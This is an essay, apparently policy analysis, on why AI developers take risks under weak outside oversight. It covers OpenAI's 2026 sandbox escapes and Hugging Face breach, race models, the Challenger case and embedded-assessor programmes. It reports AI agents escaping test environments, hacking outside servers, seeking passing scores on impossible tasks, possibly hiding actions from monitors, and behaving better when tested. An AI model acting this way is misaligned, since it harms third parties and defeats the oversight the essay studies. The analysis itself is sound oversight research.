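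Some of the tasks probably added unnecessary risk. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators believe roughly 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with an impossible task and a large computing budget kept looking for other ways to get a passing score. OpenAI could have set smaller budgets for the tasks its models had never solved, or given agents a way to report that a task was impossible. It still needed to keep some of those tasks, because developers need difficult tasks to find a model's limits.

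In July, agents escaped through flaws that even the software's maker did not know about. OpenAI had tested the environment and could not have patched those flaws in advance. But it knew in May that agents had reached the internet, and by 5 July it knew that agents had found one previously unknown flaw in the same service. Another escape was therefore fairly easy to foresee, even though OpenAI could not have predicted which flaw agents would use. It could have kept the tests offline for longer or watched the restarted runs continuously.

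The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were, because security staff see many alerts and a chronology written after an accident leaves out most of the harmless ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some signals "could" have led to an earlier response, and wrote in a blog post the same day that they "should" have. "Should" seems fair for the resumption on 7 July, when OpenAI had already found a serious break-in, but the decision on 27 June is easier to excuse.

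Misjudgment explains much of this record, as it did at Uber. OpenAI's agents also took control of the company's own research computers and read hundreds of its stored secrets, so it did not guard its own property well either. But it protected its products, which customers and regulators can see, much more carefully than its research. Weak external monitoring may have allowed that gap to persist even if nobody at the company thought about the chance of being caught.

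### How much outsiders contributed

OpenAI's internal monitoring failed in several ways between May and July. The reasoning monitors did not cover the tests, information from one team did not reach another, and an alert did not lead anyone to stop a run. Better logs or more alerts would have solved only part of this. The company had records of the misconduct in training but found it only afterwards, because it had not searched them thoroughly enough at the time.

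No outside body was observing the tests, so external monitoring had little chance to prevent the breach. The first outsider to notice was the victim, Hugging Face, a technology company that could detect an intrusion and reconstruct it in detail. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have traced the attack without help. A small organisation that runs a public wiki, by contrast, might notice only some strange edits.

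Many other disclosures followed Hugging Face's. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the incident, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is good evidence that many failures had gone unreported, but weaker evidence that OpenAI took risks because it expected failures to remain unreported.

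OpenAI's behaviour before and after exposure is more suggestive. When it privately discovered a serious break-in on 5 July, it resumed testing within two days. After the Hugging Face breach became public, it stopped all use of the research model, extended its monitoring, paused other training and invited outside reviewers. But the later breach was much worse and had harmed another company, so OpenAI had stronger reasons to act even without publicity, and it had also learned more about what its models could do. Comparing one company's responses to two such different incidents cannot show how much of the change was due to exposure rather than learning.

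In October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

By September, OpenAI no longer needed a victim's complaint before it acted. Its own monitors detected the escape on 20 September, and it paused training and told the public within five days. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of its conduct in July, said the company responded much faster and took incidents more seriously, but faulted its disclosure as slow and incomplete. By then OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny and had promised to admit embedded assessors, so its response does not show how it would behave if outsiders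 stopped paying attention.

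## How competition and tolerated failures lower the standard of care

The earlier comparison of a careful and a quick test left out rivals and past failures. Competition can put a cautious developer at a disadvantage, and staff who remember failures that hurt nobody may come to see caution as unnecessary. Both pressures can lower the standard of care even if nobody at the company thinks about being caught, and they can lower it further when no outsider is in a position to object.

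### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

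Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own, and found that it depends on what the teams know.

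If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level. With n teams, that level is μ/(en), capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose lower safety because they have little hope of winning otherwise.

If all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and sets its safety, the probability that it avoids disaster, at s. The runner-up can win only by setting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore undercut the leader unless s is at most Δ/e. When e is 1, a leader ahead by 0.4 can set its safety as high as 0.4 without being undercut, but a leader ahead by 0.1 can go no higher than 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

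The model's formulas give these chances of disaster in some sample cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first case, the more teams know, the more likely a disaster is. Extra teams usually add to the danger too. The last case, where enmity is low and skill matters little, is an exception to the rule that more knowledge is worse. Teams that know their own strength are safer there if they also know their rivals', though they are safest when they know neither.

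The most capable team wins in every version of the model. All the teams cut back on safety to get ahead, but they still finish in the same order, and the winner's AI is more dangerous.

### Telling rivals and telling a regulator

In this model, knowledge of capability increases danger. The model has no regulator, and its teams do not learn about one another's accidents, so it gives no reason to think that external monitoring in general is harmful. A regulator that could see each team's safety level and enforce a high minimum would stop the runner-up from undercutting the leader on safety, and the most capable team would still win.

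Monitoring could increase risk-taking if it revealed to rivals how close they were to one another. A published test result showing that one developer had nearly caught the leader would give both a reason to hurry, but the same result in a confidential report to a regulator would not. Reports of failures can also reveal capabilities. The news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face exposed poor containment, but it also showed competitors how well those agents could hack. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing what a developer did to contain a test and withholding the score.

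Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements. It may achieve little in practice, because developers advertise their models' scores anyway, though rivals know much less about one another's precautions.

In this highly simplified model, there is one prize, each team decides once, and a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for anyone else. Under the last assumption, teams cannot leave the damage to others, yet they still skimp on safety. Rivalry therefore causes risk by itself, and better detection of external harm would not remove that risk.

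### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a simpler race. They recruited 471 participants online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing against one other company, and both chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

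A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Players also earned units of an experimental currency, 100 of which were worth £2. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had taken more steps at the end won 100 units, and if they tied, they shared the prize.

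A winner who had made Unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In a tie, both players faced this risk.

Even at the 90 per cent maximum, the temptation to choose Unsafe was considerable. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win outright, at a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 units. Two players who always chose Unsafe could expect fewer than 7 units each.

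From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the group with a 10 per cent risk, and 56 per cent in each of the groups with a 60 or 90 per cent risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90 per cent than at 60, but did not find it. They added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Participants' results in a separate gambling task did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

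The rival's most recent choice was the best predictor of whether a participant chose Unsafe. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third with each extra step behind, a barely statistically significant result (p = 0.048). The result was not significant in a version that left out the participant's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers found the effects of rivals and race position only in exploratory analysis, after their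 planned tests had failed, and they warn against treating these effects as causal.

The experiment did not vary monitoring. Every participant could see the rival's choices, progress and accumulated risk, and there was no inspector. A setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment cannot show whether weak external monitoring makes developers careless with other people's safety. At most, it supports the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors who can see one another. A Safe choice by one player also tended to be followed by a Safe choice from the other. If companies behave similarly, publicising a developer's precautions could encourage its rivals to match them, but the behaviour of online players competing for £2 is poor evidence of what companies will do.

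*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts, who rated competitive dynamics among the most severe of 24 AI risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual, and 10 per cent or less if they took practical countermeasures. These are opinions about the size of the danger, and they do not show how it arises.

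### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Staff usually know when a competitor is pressing them, but a standard can also slip without anyone noticing. The best-known example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The cause was a failure of the O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets.

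Engineers designed the shuttle's booster joints on the assumption that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. Tests and then flights showed that it did. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History*, NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol responded by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and NASA engineer Leon Ray reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Hot gas eroded a seal on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, but managers did not mention this at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982, NASA reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup seal but continued to fly the shuttle.

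*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, describes flight reviews that gradually became less strict because officials took the survival of earlier flights as evidence that the same risk was safe to take again. On one flight, erosion had reached a third of an O-ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not designed to crack.

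The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because she expected to find misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the commission's report had led her to imagine "amoral, calculating managers". But she found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. After each flight with damage, engineers identified a cause and made a repair, and the next shuttle returned safely. She named this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes normal practice. She told Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that NASA had "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

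The Presidential Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* puts more weight on missing information. It says the officials who made the final decision did not know about the recent O-ring problems, or that Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F. It was 36°F at liftoff. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known everything.

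The two explanations are compatible, since the people who knew about the damage had grown used to it and those at the top had not heard enough about it, but they suggest different remedies. Better reporting would have helped the officials at the top. It would have done less for managers who had seen the damage and believed it was safe. The threat of a penalty would also have done less for these managers, because they did not think they were gambling. They needed someone who could see the inspection results and still held to the original rule that hot gas should never reach the seals.

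### The same process in an AI company

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to frontier developers. It describes four mechanisms, based on *Challenger*, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Production pressure reverses the burden of proof. Before the *Challenger* launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to show that flying was unsafe, although managers should have had to show that it was safe. An AI researcher whose evaluation might delay a release can likewise be expected to show that the release is unsafe.

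Feynman described how past success can give false assurance. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm after release, the company may conclude that both the model and the tests are good, and use the same tests for a more capable model.

Structural secrecy occurs when the way an organisation divides up its work keeps information from people who could act on it, even if nobody is hiding anything. For example, a former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so scattered that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

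The remaining mechanism is that independent oversight erodes as a regulator comes to trust the industry it regulates. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, whose managers overruled some of their own engineers. This mechanism applies less well to AI, which had little independent oversight to erode. AI developers have mostly written, applied and enforced their own safety policies from the start.

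These mechanisms could combine at a hypothetical AI company with a rule that agents under test must never reach the internet. One agent gets out and does nothing, so staff close the gap and carry on. When another gets out, the problem is familiar, so they let the test continue while someone investigates. When an agent later scans an outside server, staff compare this with the earlier escapes instead of with the rule, and it seems only slightly worse, even though nobody ever decided to allow scanning. OpenAI's failure to act on warnings before the July breach is consistent with this pattern, but also with poor communication and simple misjudgment.

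A record of harmless test runs is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a test setup harms an outsider once in every 50 runs on average, there is still a 67 per cent chance that 20 runs will pass without harm. The developer would need about 150 harmless runs before a risk that high looked implausible, and by then would probably be testing a different model.

Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Many organisations may tolerate small anomalies for decades without an accident, and those cases go unreported. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in five industries, though people looking for this pattern are likely to find it.

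### Telling habit from learning

A company may relax a rule because it has learned something. If a check never finds a fault and engineers understand why, dropping it frees time for better checks. Barkett and colleagues propose a way to distinguish such learning from normalisation, using successive versions of developers' published safety policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and the thresholds at which precautions apply should become stricter or more precise. If standards are slipping, they should instead follow competitive events, with more permissive wording and more exceptions for what rivals do.

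This test would be hard to apply on its own. Frontier developers release models so often that almost any revision comes soon after a competitor's launch, and a company can give a safety reason for a change it wanted for commercial reasons. Internal company records would be better evidence because they could show whether staff explained a failure before resuming a test, whether they set the stopping limit in advance, and whether they moved it after an agent crossed it. Outsiders could also look for events that once halted work and no longer do.

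By this test, OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts looks like learning, because it made the standard stricter after a failure. However, a serious accident had already forced OpenAI to act. Normalisation is more likely after near misses that harm no one and attract no attention, and outsiders seldom hear about those.

### Shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the same report, added that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester said the company should be getting more cautious, not less. City AM linked the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

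When Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the latest version of the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. The outside testers who spoke to Axios in July 2026 had a similar complaint.

Competition would explain shorter tests, and so would habituation, since several releases without a disaster can make a long test seem excessive. But shorter tests are not necessarily worse, because engineers can automate work that people once did by hand and may need less time for a model that closely resembles its predecessor. To judge between these explanations, an outsider would need to know which tests OpenAI had dropped, why it dropped them, and how long the rest took.

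### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The condition suggests the company reasons that if a developer stops while its closest rival continues, it falls behind and the public gains little protection, because the rival builds the model anyway. A company that considers itself more careful than its competitors can also argue that its pause would make the world less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* has a similar result, in which a leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead and disappears when it has no lead.

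The new policy makes a precaution depend on what competitors are doing, which is one of the signs of slipping standards that Barkett and colleagues describe. But it is a poor example of what Vaughan found at NASA. Competition explains the change better than habit does, because Anthropic made it deliberately and in public instead of drifting into it through a series of near misses.

The change also shows how little a voluntary promise binds a company. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without anyone's permission, and a regulator with full access to its records could not have objected unless a law required the pause. Still, competition does not always stop a company from pausing. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to agree to pause too.

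### Calls for a coordinated pace

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, "is starting to happen across the industry", and proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress and support global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace development, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

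Companies that support a joint slowdown while still racing on their own are behaving as the theory of races would predict. Two players who both hold back can do much better than two who both rush, but each still fears being the only one to hold back. However, their statements of support are weak evidence of sincerity, because they commit the companies to very little and because an agreed pace would also protect the leading companies' position. Anthropic and OpenAI each committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for the rest of the industry, but neither committed to slowing down on its own.

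Any such agreement would depend on external monitoring, because a developer that slows down needs to know that its competitors have done so too, and a training run is easy to hide. An inspector could confirm to all the developers that a particular run had stopped, and keep the test scores confidential. Competitors would not need to learn how capable one another's models were, knowledge that increases danger in the race model.

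## Outside assessors and what makes them effective

To confirm that a developer has paused a training run, or checked a test environment for ways a model could escape, an outside assessor needs access that the developer usually controls. A few dozen organisations worldwide do such work for AI companies, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

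In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced programmes for embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access to a developer's models, records or staff. The terms of that access determine whether the assessors give a developer a reason to run safer experiments.

### Where an assessment loses its force

An assessor deters carelessness if they are likely to notice it and someone is likely to act on the finding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessment covers a random half of a developer's hacking tests, and the assessor would notice a skipped safety check in 60 per cent of those tests. Half of the findings reach someone with authority over the company, who acts on them half the time. The chance that a skipped check has consequences is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent. In the earlier example of a careful and a quick test, skipping the check gained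 the developer $1.75 million, so the consequences would have to cost it more than about $23 million to change its decision. If the assessment covered only a tenth of the tests, they would have to cost more than about $117 million.

This calculation assumes that the developer cannot tell which tests the assessor will examine. If it can, the chance of consequences is zero for the tests that won't be examined, and no penalty is large enough to deter risk-taking in them. Even a thorough investigation deters nothing if nobody can act on the result, although the developer may still learn from it.

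A developer that selects its own assessor can get a favourable assessment even from an honest organisation. It can choose one that specialises in biological risks when its own weak point is the security of its test environments, or one that has been easy to work with before. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors.

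Payment can have a similar effect. In Gujarat, auditors reported more accurately after a reform that included paying them from a central fund. Refusing a fee removes only part of the problem. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but its reviewers acknowledged after the Hugging Face breach that it still depends on good relations with them. According to NPR, METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of those companies. Because the field is so small, a rule against all personal ties would exclude many of the people who understand the technology, far more than a rule against other business between assessor and developer.

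An assessor who sees only what the developer selects can write a report that is accurate but misleading. Before July 2026, an assessor shown only OpenAI's main training runs could have truthfully reported that AI monitors were reading the models' reasoning, and missed the unmonitored hacking tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditing standards in finance already allow. Otherwise a developer benefits from withholding the records that look worst.

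Interviews with staff can reveal what the records leave out, such as a check that is signed off but never performed. Engineers are less likely to mention such a check if a manager chose them for the interview or if the company will know who talked. The developer then has less reason to fear that an assessor will discover precautions that were recorded but not carried out.

Limits on publication matter less if the full findings still reach somebody who can act on them. Some secrecy is necessary, because a report on weak security could help a thief. But if only the developer's managers read a finding, they face no pressure from customers, investors or regulators, and they may have approved the shortcut it describes. A long delay can have much the same effect as secrecy if the model is already on sale when the report appears.

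The consequences of a bad finding are the least developed part of most assessment arrangements. A developer might have to repeat a test, stop a training run, pay a fine or only answer a letter. If the company decides how to respond, an assessor mainly helps managers who already want to be careful, by showing them what they missed.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper by contributors from more than 20 organisations, defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts require secure access to non-public information. The paper proposes a four-step scale, called AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an audit can justify.

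| Level | Time and access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off, plus some company documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
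| 2, moderate | Months at least. Samples of training and testing logs, computing records, past incidents, interviews across departments | The company's test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in areas outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years. Full access to all models and authority to examine any system or decision | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring system, collusion between several parties |
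| 4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, unannounced visits, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in established cryptography |

Auditors get different kinds of evidence at each level, as well as more of it. At level 1, they largely take the company's word for anything they cannot test through the model itself. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At level 3, they follow major decisions as the company makes them and compare its computing records with the training runs it has disclosed, since a large hidden run would leave a gap between the two. Level 4 uses methods from arms control, and auditors might take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering.

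Level 2 is the first level that matters much to a developer deciding whether to skip a precaution. Brundage and colleagues expect a level 1 audit to find dangerous abilities and glaring failures, but they don't expect auditors to detect negligence and sloppiness in safety practices until level 2. A developer determined to deceive its auditors could still succeed at level 2, but an auditor would not have needed to uncover deception to find most of the failures described so far, such as an unmonitored test or an alert that nobody acted on.

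In January 2026, the paper recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It described level 1 as already achievable and projected that level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. Very rough estimates put the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the highest levels. In the earlier example, a single careful test cost an extra $2 million, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large developer.

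The list of what each level would catch is based on expert judgement and experience in other industries, and no trial has compared auditors at different levels. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence if auditing became normal.

### Testing a model and reviewing how a company tests

Most outside assessments have examined a finished or nearly finished model. METR, for instance, reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 to assess whether it could speed up AI research and development. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR stated that its summary did not cover alignment, or whether the model follows its intended goals and limits. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

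Such tests are often rushed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release but received four, and narrowed the assessment to fit. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, evaluators often need at least 20 business days. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

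Even a perfect test of a finished model cannot show how the company behaved while building it. To learn that, an assessor has to ask who checked the test environment, which runs are monitored, and who may stop a run at night. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists a similar review, of how the company evaluates and interprets risk, as a separate kind of outside assessment.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of individual models. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release anything. The companies still decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

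Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an auditor can be right about a model and wrong about the company:

- The company has other models with weaker safeguards or wider permissions, and the auditor examined the best-behaved one.
- Staff change the filters, tools or instructions after the audit, so the same model behaves differently.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous when engineers connect them, for example when a chat model gains tools and hours in which to use them.
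- The public product is secure, but the computers that store the model's weights are not.

OpenAI's record in July closely fits the first of these. An auditor who tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its production safeguards could have given it a good report, but the tests that led to the breach ran the model without those safeguards.

The three breaches at Anthropic show a different gap, because no test of the finished model would have revealed the mistake behind them. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and that Anthropic found the intrusions months later, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its records. An assessor who read a random sample of test logs every month might have caught the mistake, and engineers who knew about the sampling would have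 had an extra reason to check the connection.

### Anthropic hires Accenture

Anthropic announced its first embedded assessor in mid-September 2026: the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide reported that the assessors would get roughly the same access as employees, so they could watch training runs, talk to staff and look into how Anthropic develops and releases its models. If Anthropic grants this access in practice, it removes several restrictions that weaken an assessment, and an engineer planning a risky test could not count on the assessors staying away.

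Accenture is much less independent financially. Anthropic pays it directly for the assessment, and since announcing a partnership in December 2025, the two companies have run a joint business group that promotes the use of Anthropic's AI tools by other companies. A harsh report on Anthropic's safety could therefore hurt sales that Accenture profits from, even if nobody at either company mentions the connection to the assessors.

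A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. When NPR asked about the potential conflict of interest, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not address it. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for assessors' access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and is discussing pilot projects with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. Accenture could also reduce the conflict by keeping the assessors' pay and promotion separate from the joint business, but its clients would need some way to verify that.

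### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the four assessors the company signed up: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI gave each of them a narrower task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months. OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
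| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A broader review of OpenAI's monitors awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December. No published results about models used only inside OpenAI |
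| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work. It must approve each assessor and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

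OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version and hears disputes that company executives cannot settle. A bad finding will reach people with authority over the company, even if the public never sees it. But the terms Transluce published do not require the committee to act, and they do not let Transluce halt a test or delay a release.

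The ban on publishing results about internal models limits the public value of the work, because outsiders can already test released models to some extent and know least about the internal ones.

Apollo has a larger team, more time and a wider view of development. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot demand a change just because a finding is unfavourable.

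Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an unusual restriction on Apollo, which cannot publish what staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule sensibly guards against publishing an employee's mistake or a rumour. But skipped precautions often leave no record, so Apollo might be able to report only that it asked about something and OpenAI declined to confirm it.

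METR's assessment has the most clearly limited scope. METR can decide for itself what to look for in one very large training run, and the results may reveal a lot about how that run went wrong. They cannot show whether staff were careful in OpenAI's many other runs. If the company's engineers know which run METR is studying, the assessment gives them little extra reason to be careful in the others.

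Goodfire's work is closest to ordinary consulting. Mowshowitz compared it to contract work and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly declined. Helping a company find faults during training can reduce harm directly, but an adviser who reports mainly to the company's researchers does little to make outsiders more likely to learn of a failure.

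On the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Apollo's assessment comes nearest to level 2, though only for one kind of risk. Transluce's has the short duration of level 1 and some of the access of level 2. Anthropic's promised access resembles level 3, but that level also requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. Anthropic has offered wider access to Accenture, which has a financial interest in good relations with it, while OpenAI has offered narrower access to groups that include an unpaid nonprofit. Unless Accenture and the groups assessing OpenAI publish comparable findings, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether financial ties or narrower access weakens an assessment more.

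### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Much of the criticism concerns Sam Altman's pledge on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to assessors. Altman spoke of "employee-like access", but Transluce has said that its own access is not comparable.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots, which is hard if the company has chosen in advance whom the assessors may ask.

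Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors investigate and can set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the main restrictions the article described also appear in the assessors' own announcements. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's task is less extensive than the broad survey METR had proposed in October. METR had argued that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions.

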